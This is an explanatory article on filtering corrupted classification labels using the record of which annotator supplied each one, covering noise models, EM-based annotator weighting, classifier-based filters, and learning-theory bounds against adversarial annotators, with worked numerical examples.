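# Using annotator identity to filter corrupted training labels

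## Training labels, annotators and the ways labels go wrong

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to sort things into classes from examples that come with the answer. To build a classifier for handwritten digits, for instance, an engineer collects thousands of images, labels each one from 0 to 9, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its output agrees with the labels. If the labels are good and plentiful, the classifier will also identify the digit correctly in most new images.

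Training labels come from annotators, which can be people, accounts on a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or other models. Large datasets need many annotators. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageNet, the image collection behind much of modern computer vision, has about 14 million annotations from about 25,000 Mechanical Turk workers.

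Some labels are wrong, and a classifier trained on them tends to reproduce the errors. A project has no full list of correct answers to check the labels against, since it would not have needed annotators if it did. But projects often record who labelled each example. Filtering by annotator identity means using that record to find bad labels and drop or replace them before training. The record is easy to keep, but it is hard to use as evidence about a particular label, because in many datasets only one annotator labelled each example and there is no second opinion to compare.

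### Notation and a running example

The notation follows Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*. Annotators are numbered $j = 1, \dots, J$. Annotator $j$ receives a set of examples $X_j$ and returns one label for each. No example belongs to two sets, so $X_1, \dots, X_J$ divide the training data into separate parts. This division is called the partition, and there is a record of which annotator labeled each part. Example $x_i$ has a correct label $y_i$, one of $K$ classes, and a given label $\hat{y}_i$. The given label is corrupted if $\hat{y}_i \neq y_i$.

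All this depends on a correct label existing. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, point out that some inputs have several possible answers with different probabilities, and they count a label as wrong only if its true probability falls below a chosen threshold. The choice of threshold matters little for labeling digits but a great deal for judging whether a comment is toxic.

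Labels go wrong in two ways. A natural error is a wrong label that an annotator gives in good faith, out of haste or ignorance or because the image is unclear. An adversarial label is one that an annotator chooses in order to mislead the learner. Dawson and Polikar describe an adversary who works out the most plausible label, as an honest annotator would, and then reports the second most plausible. For example, the adversary might label a clear 4 as a 9, which does more harm than a random digit because it looks like an honest mistake. An adversary whose best guess is wrong may report the correct label by accident. In one run with simulated annotators on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Dawson and Polikar counted 1,168 images on which an adversary would have done so.

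Suppose ten annotators each label 1,000 randomly assigned images of digits. Seven work in good faith and get 10% wrong, slightly more than the 7.6% that Dawson and Polikar's simulated annotators got wrong on MNIST. The other three are equally skilled adversaries who report their second guess instead of their best one. Each adversary's best guess is right on 900 images, so the labels reported for those images are wrong. If the second guess is right on half of the remaining 100, each adversary produces 950 corrupted labels.

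| Annotators | Labels | Corrupted labels | Share corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in good faith | 7,000 | 700 | 10% |
| 3 adversarial | 3,000 | 2,850 | 95% |
| All 10 | 10,000 | 3,550 | 35.5% |

Four fifths of the corrupted labels are in three of the ten parts of the data. Someone who merges the parts and discards the annotators' names sees only the bottom row. A theorem on merged data makes this loss precise.

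### Three models of label noise

Any method for finding corrupted labels rests on some picture of how they arise. The simplest picture in common use is class-conditional noise, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the correct class and on nothing else. A $K \times K$ table describes it completely:

$$T_{ks} = P(\hat{y} = s \mid y = k).$$

Each row sums to 1, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct label. If $T_{4,9} = 0.06$, then 6% of 4s get the label 9, whether they are drawn neatly or badly. A table like this for a single annotator is called that annotator's confusion matrix.

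Annotators are more likely to label a 4 as a 9 if its top is closed. Models of instance-dependent noise account for this by letting the table vary with the example, so that $T_{ks}$ becomes $T_{ks}(x)$. Class-conditional noise is the special case in which $T(x)$ is the same for every $x$.

Annotator-dependent noise adds the last ingredient, the person:

$$T^{(j)}_{ks}(x) = P(\hat{y} = s \mid y = k,\ x,\ \text{annotator } j).$$

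This model reduces to instance-dependent noise when $J = 1$, as Dawson and Polikar note, and also when all $J$ annotators share one table. So each model contains the one before it. The running example needs the most general model, because the label on a given 4 depends both on how the 4 looks and on whether an adversary labeled it.

More general noise models need more data. With ten classes, a confusion matrix has 90 free entries (ten rows with nine free numbers in each), so ten annotators need 900. If the noise also depends on the image, the model needs a function of the image for each annotator, which can't be written out as a table. *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* (2023) fits these functions with neural networks. It fills gaps in one annotator's record with noise patterns from similar annotators, because methods for instance-dependent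 noise otherwise need many labels from one source. Many practical methods compromise by using one fixed confusion matrix per annotator, which ignores differences between examples.

### Repeated labels and what they cost

The usual remedy for unreliable annotators is majority vote, which asks several of them to label the same example and takes the most common answer. If three good-faith annotators from the running example err independently, at least two are right with probability $0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$, so the error rate drops from 10% to under 3%. Majority vote is less reliable when some annotators are adversaries. If three of the ten annotators are chosen at random, at least two are adversaries in 22 of the 120 possible draws, or about 18%. Two adversaries who give the same wrong digit outvote the third annotator.

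Majority vote gives everyone an equal say, and some annotators deserve less. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to weigh them. Their problem was errors in patient records, where nobody knew the true entry, and they showed that one can estimate each observer's error rates anyway. The model assumes that every annotator has a fixed confusion matrix $C^{(j)}$ and that, once the correct class is given, annotators err independently of one another. If $q_k$ is the overall frequency of class $k$, the probability that example $i$ belongs to class $k$ is then

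$$P(y_i = k \mid \text{labels}) \propto q_k \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\hat{y}_{ij}},$$

where the product runs over the annotators who labelled the example and $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is what annotator $j$ answered.

Neither the confusion matrices nor the correct classes are known at the start, so the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates them in turn. It first treats the majority vote as the correct class and estimates each annotator's matrix by counting how often they gave each label to items in each class. It then recomputes the class probabilities with the formula, re-estimates the matrices from those probabilities, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. Consistent errors become useful, because once the matrix shows that an annotator labels 4s as 9s, a 9 from that annotator is evidence for a 4.

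The gains over majority vote on real crowdsourced data are useful but vary by dataset. In a comparison that Ibrahim and colleagues reproduce, the error rate fell from 21.3% to 12.0% on the Bluebird dataset (108 items, 39 annotators), but only from 34.9% to 30.0% on the much larger TREC dataset.

None of this works with one label per example, because the majority vote is then just that label. Every annotator therefore agrees with the provisional truth on every example, and Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) observe in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that EM then estimates every annotator to be perfect. Later rounds don't change that estimate. A better starting point would not help much either, because without a second label and without looking at the images, we would know only how often annotator $j$ used each digit. Those frequencies give nine free numbers from which to estimate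 90 error rates. For example, an annotator who swaps 4s and 9s throughout produces much the same totals as an accurate one.

Item overlap is the degree to which annotators labelled the same examples, and it is zero under the partition. Input overlap is the degree to which their examples come from the same distribution. Random assignment ensures input overlap even when no two annotators label the same example.

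With a fixed number of labels, a project that collects more labels per item covers fewer items. Ten thousand labels cover 10,000 images once or 3,333 images three times. The simulations in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) use the same trade-off at a smaller scale, with 250 human judgments covering 250 items once or 50 items five times. Projects seldom collect more than three to five labels per example, and Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) remark in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* that the usual "three annotators per item" is a convention few people check. They tested it on three collections of dialogue with emotion labels by measuring how well some annotators' votes predict another annotator's vote on the same utterance. On the IEMOCAP collection, the first vote cut the prediction loss by 0.583 nats (a unit of information) and the second by a further 0.221. On all three collections, the second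 vote reduced the loss by less than two fifths as much as the first.

Whether to label fewer examples several times each or more examples once depends on what else costs money and on what the learner can do with single labels. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis found in *Get Another Label?* (2008) that when unlabelled examples cost something to process, even labelling everything several times can bring a considerable advantage, and choosing which examples to relabel is generally better still. When examples are free, however, an analysis by Khetan and colleagues favours labelling each example once, provided that there are two classes, the annotators are equally skilled and right at least 82.5% of the time, and the budget is large. The result compares upper bounds on the error and assumes a method that can judge annotators against a trained classifier. Without such a method, repeated labelling can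 be better. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, about four in five simulated annotators answered at random, and a learner that relied on standard EM did better as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, even though it had correspondingly fewer images.

### Filtering without the annotators' names

Most datasets with single labels get a different treatment that ignores annotators. Brodley and Friedl (2011) gave the classic version in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, which first appeared in 1999. Their method splits the training data into, say, four parts, trains several classifiers of different kinds on three of them, and has those classifiers classify the fourth. It repeats this until every part has been classified. It treats any label that the classifiers contradict as suspect, removes those examples, and trains the final classifier on the rest.

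How many classifiers must object is a matter of choice. A majority filter discards an example when more than half of them disagree with its label, a consensus filter only when all of them do. Brodley and Friedl tested both with three algorithms (a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear one) on five datasets, into which they introduced errors between classes that experts said people really confuse. On 3,398 satellite observations of land cover, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached these accuracies on clean test data:

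| Training labels corrupted | No filter | Majority filter | Consensus filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| 6.8% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 86.1% |
| 14.2% | 76.5% | 85.0% | 82.8% |
| 29.4% | 67.3% | 75.0% | 72.9% |

Filtering recovers most of the accuracy lost at moderate noise and about a third of it at the highest level, but it also discards good examples and keeps bad ones. With 14.2% of the labels corrupted, the majority filter threw out 20% of the good examples and kept 18% of the bad ones, while the consensus filter threw out only 7% of the good and kept 42% of the bad. At the lowest noise level, the majority filter discarded 569 examples on average to catch 101 of the 106 planted errors. Some of the other 468 may also have been mislabeled, since nobody had verified the original labels. Accuracy still improved because, with plenty of data, losing a good example hurts accuracy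 less than keeping a bad one.

The examples that a filter wrongly discards are often unusual ones, because a classifier that has learned the general rule cannot distinguish a correctly labelled exception from an error. On a dataset of bush-fire severity in Australia with no artificially added label errors, the majority filter kept only about 49 of the 972 days on which a fire had occurred, leaving a training set made up almost entirely of days without fire. Brodley and Friedl suspected that the weather measurements could not separate the severity grades, or that the grades were too subjective.

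A deeper weakness is that the classifiers doing the checking learned from the same corrupted labels. They learn systematic mistakes, though scattered ones mostly cancel out. Later detectors share this weakness. George and colleagues survey many of them and find that most still probe a trained model for signs that an example does not fit. They concede that such probes may fail when noise is excessive, and their study excludes deliberate data poisoning.

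In the ten-annotator example, an identity-blind filter can still work. Roughly 64% of the labels for each kind of image are correct, so a decent classifier should still predict the correct digit and flag many of the adversaries' wrong labels. This depends on how many labels the adversaries contribute. If each of the three submitted about 2,500 labels instead of 1,000, and they agreed on which wrong digit looks most plausible, their answer would begin to outnumber the correct one. The classifiers would then learn the wrong answer, and the filter would start discarding the honest labels.

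## What knowing the annotator adds

In *Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability*, Capstick, Palermo and colleagues (2022) argue for keeping track of where data come from, using the case of ten annotators who supply equal shares of a dataset. Nine are always right, and the tenth is wrong half the time. A label drawn at random from the merged data is wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. That probability rises to 0.5 if we know the tenth annotator gave the label, and falls to zero if we know someone else did. In a dataset of 10,000 labels, dropping the tenth annotator removes all 500 corrupted labels along with 500 correct ones. Discarding 1,000 labels at random would remove only about 50 corrupted ones.

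The calculation assumes someone already knows which annotator is unreliable. Capstick and colleagues estimate each annotator's reliability during training from how badly a shared neural network fits that annotator's data. But it isn't obvious that unreliable annotators can be identified when nobody has the correct labels and those annotators may be trying to hide. Learning theory gives a fairly precise answer, which depends on what the adversarial annotators can do.

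### The limit on merged data

In 1993 Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a limit on learning from a single pool of examples. Suppose that each example falls into an adversary's hands with probability $\alpha$, and that the adversary can then replace both the input and its label. No learner can guarantee an error rate below

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

however many examples it gets. For $\alpha = 0.2$ the limit is 25%.

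*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short version of the proof that needs only two inputs, a common one with an agreed label and a rarer one that could belong to either of two classes. If $\alpha = 0.2$ and the rarer input makes up a quarter of the honest data, then about 8,000 of 10,000 examples are honest, and 2,000 of those show the rarer input with the right label. The adversary uses the remaining 2,000 examples to show the same input with the wrong label. The data now look the same whichever label is correct, so a learner can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error on a quarter of all future inputs. Collecting more data doesn't help because both counts grow together.

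The argument applies only to classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. A classifier that tosses a coin on the disputed input is wrong there half the time, for an overall error of 12.5%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that learners can get arbitrarily close to this halved limit in general with a reasonable number of examples, though the remaining error can't be eliminated.

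### Comparing annotators with one another

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, asked what changes if the examples are grouped by annotator. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard framework for such guarantees.) Each of $N$ annotators ($J$ in the previous section) supplies $m$ examples. Of these annotators, $k$ are honest, meaning that their examples and labels are independent draws from one common distribution. The remaining fraction $\alpha = (N-k)/N$ is corrupt.

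The analysis covers two kinds of adversary. A fixed-set adversary controls certain annotators from the start, as when three of the ten people hired are colluding. A flexible-set adversary sees everyone's data before choosing which annotators to take over, up to the same number, which is closer to someone who has broken into the labelling platform. The flexible-set adversary is stronger because it can bias the data merely by choosing whose honest work to destroy. Both can replace the inputs as well as the labels in the datasets they control, and both know which learning algorithm will be used on the data.

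The defence rests on a measure of how far apart two annotators are. For a classifier $h$, let $\hat R_i(h)$ be the share of annotator $i$'s examples on which $h$ disagrees with the given label. The discrepancy distance between annotators $i$ and $j$ is

$$d(S_i, S_j) = \sup_{h \in \mathcal H} \left| \hat R_i(h) - \hat R_j(h) \right|,$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the set of classifiers that the learner is willing to consider. In words, we look for the classifier whose error rate differs most between the two annotators' data. No example needs two labels, because $h$ meets each annotator on that annotator's own examples. In the running example, a classifier that always gives the correct digit disagrees with 10% of a good-faith annotator's labels and 95% of an adversary's, so those two are at least 0.85 apart.

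The filter keeps each annotator who is within a threshold of at least half of the others, then trains an ordinary classifier on the merged data of everyone it kept. Suppose that $m$ examples are enough to measure the error rate of every classifier in $\mathcal H$ to within $s$. Any two honest annotators are then within $2s$ of each other, so if the threshold is $2s$ and honest annotators are in the majority, the filter keeps all of them. It may keep some adversaries too, but each of those must be within $2s$ of at least one honest annotator, and so within $3s$ of the truth.

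Since at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the kept annotators are corrupt, together they can shift the measured error of any classifier by at most $3\alpha s$. In common settings $s$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. This leads to the main result, a bound on the excess error, which is the gap between the trained classifier and the best one in $\mathcal H$. Against a fixed-set adversary it is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{km}} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{m}},$$

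with constants and logarithmic factors omitted. The first term is the usual cost of learning from $km$ honest examples, and the second is what the adversaries add. Unlike the limit for merged data, the whole expression goes to zero as $m$ grows.

If ten annotators each provide 1,000 labels, as in the running example, but two of them are adversaries instead of three, then $\alpha = 0.2$ and $k = 8$, and the two terms are 0.011 and 0.006. The table shows how the terms change when the labels are collected in other ways, with a fifth of the annotators corrupt in every case.

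| Annotators | Labels each | $1/\sqrt{km}$ | $\alpha/\sqrt{m}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0112 | 0.0063 | 0.0175 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.0035 | 0.0063 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.0035 | 0.0020 | 0.0055 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0112 | 0.0632 | 0.0744 |

The first and last rows contain the same 10,000 labels, but spreading them over a thousand annotators makes the adversaries' term ten times larger. An honest annotator who trained alone on 1,000 labels would have a term of $1/\sqrt{1000} = 0.032$, so pooling labels helps even when a fifth of the other annotators are malicious.

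These numbers leave out large constants, so they aren't error rates. For two classes, Konstantinov and colleagues also give a version of the bound that includes most of the constants. With ten annotators, 1,000 labels each and 95% confidence, the parts of that bound that don't depend on the choice of classifier already add up to about 0.21, which is hardly better than Kearns and Li's 0.25. With 100,000 labels per annotator, the same parts would fall to 0.02, while the limit for merged data would not change. This is also a worst-case bound, and a project would usually do much better.

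Against the flexible-set adversary, the second term becomes $\sqrt[4]{\alpha}/\sqrt m$, or 0.021 in the first row of the table. The researchers suspect that the fourth root comes from their method of proof. The learner does not need to know $\alpha$ in either case, and if everyone is honest, it keeps the usual learning rate.

*A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) reaches nearly the same rate with a different filter. The filter computes how often a given event, such as "the classifier outputs 4 and the label is 9", occurs in each annotator's batch, then takes the median of these frequencies. It penalizes batches that are further from the median than chance would explain, and removes batches until the total penalty is small. If a fraction $\beta$ of the batches is corrupt and each batch holds $n$ examples, training on the merged data can have an excess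 error of order $\beta$, while training on the cleaned batches reduces it to order $\beta\sqrt{\log(1/\beta)/n}$. Two such different filters reach almost the same rate, which suggests that the gain comes from grouping the data by annotator. Neither filter is practical for everyday use, because the general guarantees ignore computing time and Jain and Orlitsky's fast classification algorithm handles only inputs that are single numbers.

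### What the guarantee assumes

A majority of the annotators must be honest, regardless of how many labels each one supplied. If five of ten annotators are honest and the other five agree on a different labelling, nothing in the data shows which five are honest. The theorem also requires all honest annotators to make the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates, as the seven good-faith annotators of the running example do. If six annotators label every open-topped 4 as a 9 and four careful ones label it correctly, then with enough data the filter keeps the six and rejects the four. The guarantee is therefore about predicting the label most annotators would give, which may not be the correct one.

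The second assumption is that everyone's examples come from the same distribution. Random assignment takes care of this for annotators who label what they receive. Without it, one annotator may get neat handwriting and another scrawls, and a classifier will have different error rates on their data even if both label perfectly. The filter can't tell this from corruption. (A later section deals with input distributions that differ.)

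The third is that each annotator supplies enough labels. Suppose good-faith annotators get 10% of their labels wrong and adversaries corrupt 30% of theirs. Even if we knew the correct answers, ten labels per annotator would be too few to separate the two groups reliably. A rule that rejects anyone with three or more errors would reject 7% of the good-faith annotators and keep 38% of the adversaries. With 1,000 labels each, good-faith annotators would have about 100 errors and adversaries about 300, and the two groups would hardly ever overlap. ImageNet's workers averaged about 560 annotations each, but many of them may have done only a few dozen.

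Hiring more annotators doesn't get around this. Konstantinov and colleagues prove in their third theorem that for any learner, however well it uses the partition, there is a case in which the error exceeds $\alpha/(8m)$ with probability greater than 1/20. This bound doesn't depend on the number of annotators. The proof again uses a common input and a rare one, this time so rare that most annotators never see it. Whenever the rare input appears in an honest annotator's data, an adversary submits a copy of that annotator's whole dataset with the rare input's label reversed, so every dataset that supports one answer is matched by one that supports the other. Doubling the number of annotators doubles the number of honest datasets to copy, but also the number of adversaries to copy them. The bound is tiny, 0.000025 for $\alpha = 0.2$ and $m = 1{,}000$, and far below the $\alpha/\sqrt m$ that the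 filter achieves. Still, it shows that for a fixed share of adversaries the error can go to zero only if $m$ grows.

How many labels are enough also depends on how flexible the classifiers in $\mathcal H$ are. A large neural network can memorise 1,000 labels. If $\mathcal H$ contains networks that fit annotator 1's examples perfectly and get all of annotator 2's wrong, the discrepancy distance between the two annotators is 1, even though both may be honest. Every annotator then looks equally far from every other, so the filter can't distinguish corrupted annotators from honest ones. The theorem excludes this case by requiring uniform convergence: measured error rates must approach the true ones for all classifiers in $\mathcal H$ at once. For deep networks, the result is therefore better read as proof that the partition contains useful information than as a method for extracting it.

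### Does merging really fail?

The second theorem of Konstantinov and colleagues seems to make the record of annotators a necessity. It concerns any learner that merges the data and then trains in whatever way it likes. For every such learner there is a problem that some classifier in $\mathcal H$ solves perfectly, and a fixed-set adversary who pushes the learner's error above

$$\frac{\alpha}{8(1-\alpha)}$$

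with probability greater than 1/20. For $\alpha = 0.2$ that is an error of about 3%. As with Kearns and Li, no amount of data makes it smaller. They conclude that the common practice of merging everything and minimising the error on the result is not robust.

Whether this applies to a labelling project depends on what the adversary does in the proof, which is in the paper's supplement. The proof again uses a common input and a rare one, and for $\alpha = 0.2$ the rare input has probability 0.125. With ten annotators and 1,000 examples each, the eight honest annotators together hold about 1,000 correctly labelled copies of the rare input. The adversary counts these copies and puts the same number, with the wrong label, into the two datasets it controls. It fills the rest of those datasets with correctly labelled copies of the common input. The merged data then contains about 1,000 correct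 labels for the rare input and equally many wrong ones, so the learner can't tell from that data which label is correct.

If two annotators received their 2,000 examples by random assignment, they would hold only about 250 copies of the rare input. Even if they mislabeled all 250, the correct label would still win by 1,000 to 250. To carry out the attack in the proof, they would have to invent another 750 copies. The adversary in that proof therefore alters inputs as well as labels, as does the adversary in the third theorem, who copies other people's datasets. An annotator who can only label images chosen by the project can neither invent inputs nor copy datasets.

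Some contributors do control their inputs, such as people who write questions for a language model and then rate its answers, or hospitals that send in patient records. For them the theorem applies as it stands, and merging is a mistake. The partition defeats the attack easily because half of each of the two corrupt datasets consists of wrongly labelled rare inputs, so the correct classifier has an error rate of 50% on those two datasets and zero on all the others.

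### When annotators can only change labels

For ordinary labelling the conclusion is nearly the reverse. Suppose annotators change only labels, examples are assigned to them at random, honest labels are correct, and adversaries supply a fraction $\alpha < 1/2$ of the data. Let $c$ be the correct classifier and $h$ any other, with true error rate $R(h)$. We compare how often $c$ and $h$ disagree with the merged labels $\hat y$.

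Where $h$ and $c$ give the same answer, they agree or disagree with the label together, so only the inputs on which they differ matter. These make up a share $R(h)$ of the total. Because assignment is random, honest annotators labelled a fraction $1-\alpha$ of them, and each of those labels counts against $h$. Adversaries labelled the remaining fraction $\alpha$. The worst they can do is to answer exactly as $h$ does, so that each of their labels counts against $c$. In the limit of many examples, therefore,

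$$P(h(x) \neq \hat y) - P(c(x) \neq \hat y) \;\geq\; (1-\alpha)R(h) - \alpha R(h) \;=\; (1-2\alpha)\,R(h).$$

The right-hand side is positive for every $h$ that makes any errors. If the correct classifier $c$ is among the candidates, a learner that picks the candidate that disagrees least with the merged labels will therefore pick $c$, without knowing who labelled what. For $\alpha = 0.2$, a classifier that is wrong on 5% of images has a disagreement rate with the merged labels at least 3 percentage points higher than that of $c$. The argument works for any number of classes.

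A theorem by Robert Sloan, which Diochnos proves for two classes and a finite set of candidate classifiers, turns this into a number of examples. To get an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2 (1-2\alpha)^2} \ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

merged labels. For a million candidates, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, this comes to about 39,000. The adversary may plan ahead and take earlier labels into account, but chance decides which examples it gets.

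That last condition matters because an adversary who chooses which labels to change can concentrate the errors. Diochnos also constructs a case in which such an adversary can force an error of $\varepsilon$ by changing slightly more than $\varepsilon/2$ of the labels. In the running example, there are about 1,000 images of each digit. Two adversaries with 2,000 labels who could pick their own images might choose 501 images each of the 1s, 4s and 7s, and give all the chosen images of a digit the same wrong label. They would outvote the honest annotators on three digits out of ten. For such adversaries, Blanc puts the best achievable error at $2\alpha$ for classifiers that give fixed answers and $\alpha$ for randomised ones, so more data again cannot remove all the error. Letting annotators choose their own tasks is therefore a bigger risk than losing the record of who did them.

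*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) gives another reason to think that label changes are the milder threat. In a linear model with $D$ parameters, an attacker who designs the inputs can make every example push the model in exactly the desired direction. An attacker who only changes labels has to use naturally occurring inputs, which point in all directions, so each example pushes the model only a little in the desired one. Hoang estimates informally that changing labels is $\sqrt D$ times less harmful, a factor of 100 for a model with 10,000 parameters.

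### Where the record matters most

If merging works in the limit, annotators' names are useful only when one of the conditions fails or there are too few labels to get close to the limit. A shortage of labels is the most common reason to use them. In Sloan's formula, merging requires $1/(1-2\alpha)^2$ times as many labels as clean data would. Perfectly identifying and dropping the adversaries would require only $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as many, to replace the lost labels.

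| Share of labels from adversaries | Labels needed if merged | Labels needed with perfect filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 1.25 times |
| 30% | 6.25 times | 1.4 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 1.7 times |
| 49% | 2,500 times | 2 times |

If 10% of the labels are corrupted, a project may reasonably decide not to filter them. At 40%, it would need a very large dataset to make up for not filtering. The formula gives a sufficient number of labels, which may be more than the minimum, and no real filter is perfect. For a small dataset, the benefit also depends on having few annotators, because ten labels per person are too few to judge anyone's reliability.

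Errors by honest annotators make merging riskier, because adversaries can add their votes to them. If honest annotators get a certain kind of image wrong with probability $e$, and always in the same way, the correct label keeps its majority only as long as

$$(1-\alpha)(1-e) > \tfrac12.$$

With three adversaries out of ten and the average error rate of 10%, the correct label gets 63% of the votes and wins. But errors are more common on difficult images. On badly drawn 4s, the good-faith annotators might be wrong 40% of the time, and then the correct label gets only 42% of the votes if the adversaries all choose the popular wrong answer. A learner trained on the merged labels would get these images wrong however many it saw. Without the adversaries' labels, the correct answer would lead by 60% to 40%. An adversary who knows this can answer honestly on the easy images and lie only on the hard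 ones, which also makes the lies harder to notice.

Knowing who supplied each label helps most when adversaries supply most of the data. If the three adversaries in the running example submit 2,500 labels each, they account for 52% of the labels but still only 30% of the annotators, so the inequality for merged data gives no protection. Hoang describes a form of training that first averages the error within each annotator's data, then combines the results with a rule that resists outliers, such as the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Security then depends on the fraction of annotators who are bad, and an adversary gains no influence by submitting more labels. A cruder version is to use at most 1,000 labels from each annotator. Both methods depend on each name in the record belonging to a different person.

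## Judging annotators by comparison with a shared model

Konstantinov and colleagues compare each pair of annotators by looking for the classifier whose error rate differs most between the two. This comparison fails with large neural networks, because a flexible enough network can make any two annotators look different. A simpler approach is to train one shared model on all the labels, then check how often its predictions match each annotator's labels. If most labels are right, the model will mostly be right too, and an annotator whose labels often differ from its predictions is probably giving bad labels. No example needs a second label, because each label is compared with the model's prediction.

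In the running example, good-faith annotators get 10% of their labels wrong and adversaries get 95% wrong. Suppose a shared model labels 90% of each annotator's images correctly. It then agrees with a good-faith annotator on at least 80% of the images, because both are right at least that often. It agrees with an adversary on at most 15%, because they can agree only on the 5% that the adversary labels correctly and the 10% that the model gets wrong. The two groups are therefore easy to tell apart, even though the model makes many mistakes.

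The comparison fails if the model has memorised the labels. A large network can fit all 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, and its predictions then match every annotator's labels. So any method of this kind must stop the model from fitting the wrong labels it is meant to expose. Like the pairwise comparison, it also needs images to be assigned at random, so that no annotator scores worse merely for having received harder ones.

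### Capping each annotator's influence

*Good Learners for Evil Teachers* (Dekel and Shamir, 2009) built the idea into a support vector machine, a standard classifier that in its simplest form separates two classes with a straight boundary. With classes $+1$ and $-1$, it learns a weight vector $w$ and predicts the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$. The margin of a training example $x_i$ with given label $\hat y_i$ is $\hat y_i \langle w, x_i\rangle$. It is positive if the prediction matches the label, and large if the example lies well inside the region for that label. Training penalises every example with a margin below 1. It also penalises large weights, which limits how far the boundary can adapt to odd labels.

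The resulting $w$ is a weighted sum of the training examples. Each example has a dual variable $\alpha_i$, which measures its influence on the boundary. With $m$ examples, $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and $1/m$. It is 0 when the example's margin is above 1 and $1/m$ when the margin is below 1. Wrongly labelled examples tend to lie on the wrong side of a good boundary, so their $\alpha_i$ tends to be $1/m$, and an annotator who flips labels has an unusually high average $\alpha$.

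Dekel and Shamir add a constraint that rules this out. If annotator $j$ labelled the $n_j$ examples in $X_j$, then

$$\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x_i \in X_j} \alpha_i \;\le\; \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i + \frac{\epsilon}{m\sqrt{n_j}},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how much slack each annotator gets. In words, nobody's examples may pull much harder than the average example does. The effect is to demand a smaller margin on a suspect annotator's labels and a slightly larger one on everyone else's.

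Random assignment makes the cap fair, provided the malicious annotators don't know which examples the good ones have. We can then treat the process as if the good annotators' examples were labeled first, the model was trained on all the data, and those examples were then randomly divided among the good annotators. A good annotator's average $\alpha$ is therefore the average of a random sample from the good annotators' pool, and should be close to the pool's average. Chance deviations shrink like $1/\sqrt{n_j}$, which is why the slack has that form.

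Their Proposition 1 turns this into a probability. Let $b$ be the share of all examples that malicious annotators labelled, and choose $\epsilon$ so that $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_j} > b$ for every good annotator. Then the cap leaves every good annotator alone with probability at least

$$1 - \sum_{j\ \text{good}} \exp\!\left(-2 n_j \left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_j}} - b\right)^2\right).$$

Suppose 1,000 examples are split among 40 annotators, 25 each, a quarter of the annotators are malicious, and $\epsilon = 3$. Then $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_j} = 3/5 = 0.6$ and $b = 0.25$, so each good annotator contributes $\exp(-2 \times 25 \times 0.35^2) \approx 0.0022$ to the sum. The 30 good annotators together contribute 0.066, which leaves a probability above 0.93.

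The cap spares the good annotators partly because it is so loose. Its slack is $0.6/m$, and no example can pull harder than $1/m$ even without the cap. Dekel and Shamir also bound how much the malicious labels can worsen the machine's fit to the good ones. The cap multiplies that bound by a factor with two parts, the share of good examples with small margins and a term for the slack. In the example with 25 labels each, the slack term alone is 0.8, so the cap lowers the bound by at most a fifth. More labels per annotator help. With 1,000 each and $\epsilon = 10$, the slack term falls to 0.42, and the probability that the cap spares every good annotator rises above 0.99.

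The cap did better in experiments than these bounds suggest. Dekel and Shamir used 800,000 Reuters news articles in four broad categories, such as economics and markets, and trained machines to tell each pair of categories apart. They assigned the training articles at random to 100 simulated annotators, then flipped every label from 5 of them, from 10, and so on up to 40. For each of the six pairs they measured excess error, the rise in test error over a machine trained on clean labels.

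The capped machine was consistently no worse than the standard one, and its advantage grew with the number of malicious annotators. On three of the six problems, its excess error was 20% of the standard machine's when malicious annotators were most numerous. So if the flipped labels lowered the standard machine's accuracy by five percentage points, they lowered the capped machine's by one.

These experiments used $\epsilon = 1$, far tighter than Proposition 1 allows for annotators with so many articles. The proposition is conservative because it covers malicious labels that the machine fits easily, which would lower the overall average and make good annotators look bad by comparison. Flipped labels raise the average instead. When the average doesn't fall, by the same argument each good annotator has at most an $e^{-2}$ (about 14%) chance of hitting the cap at $\epsilon = 1$, however many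 labels they supplied.

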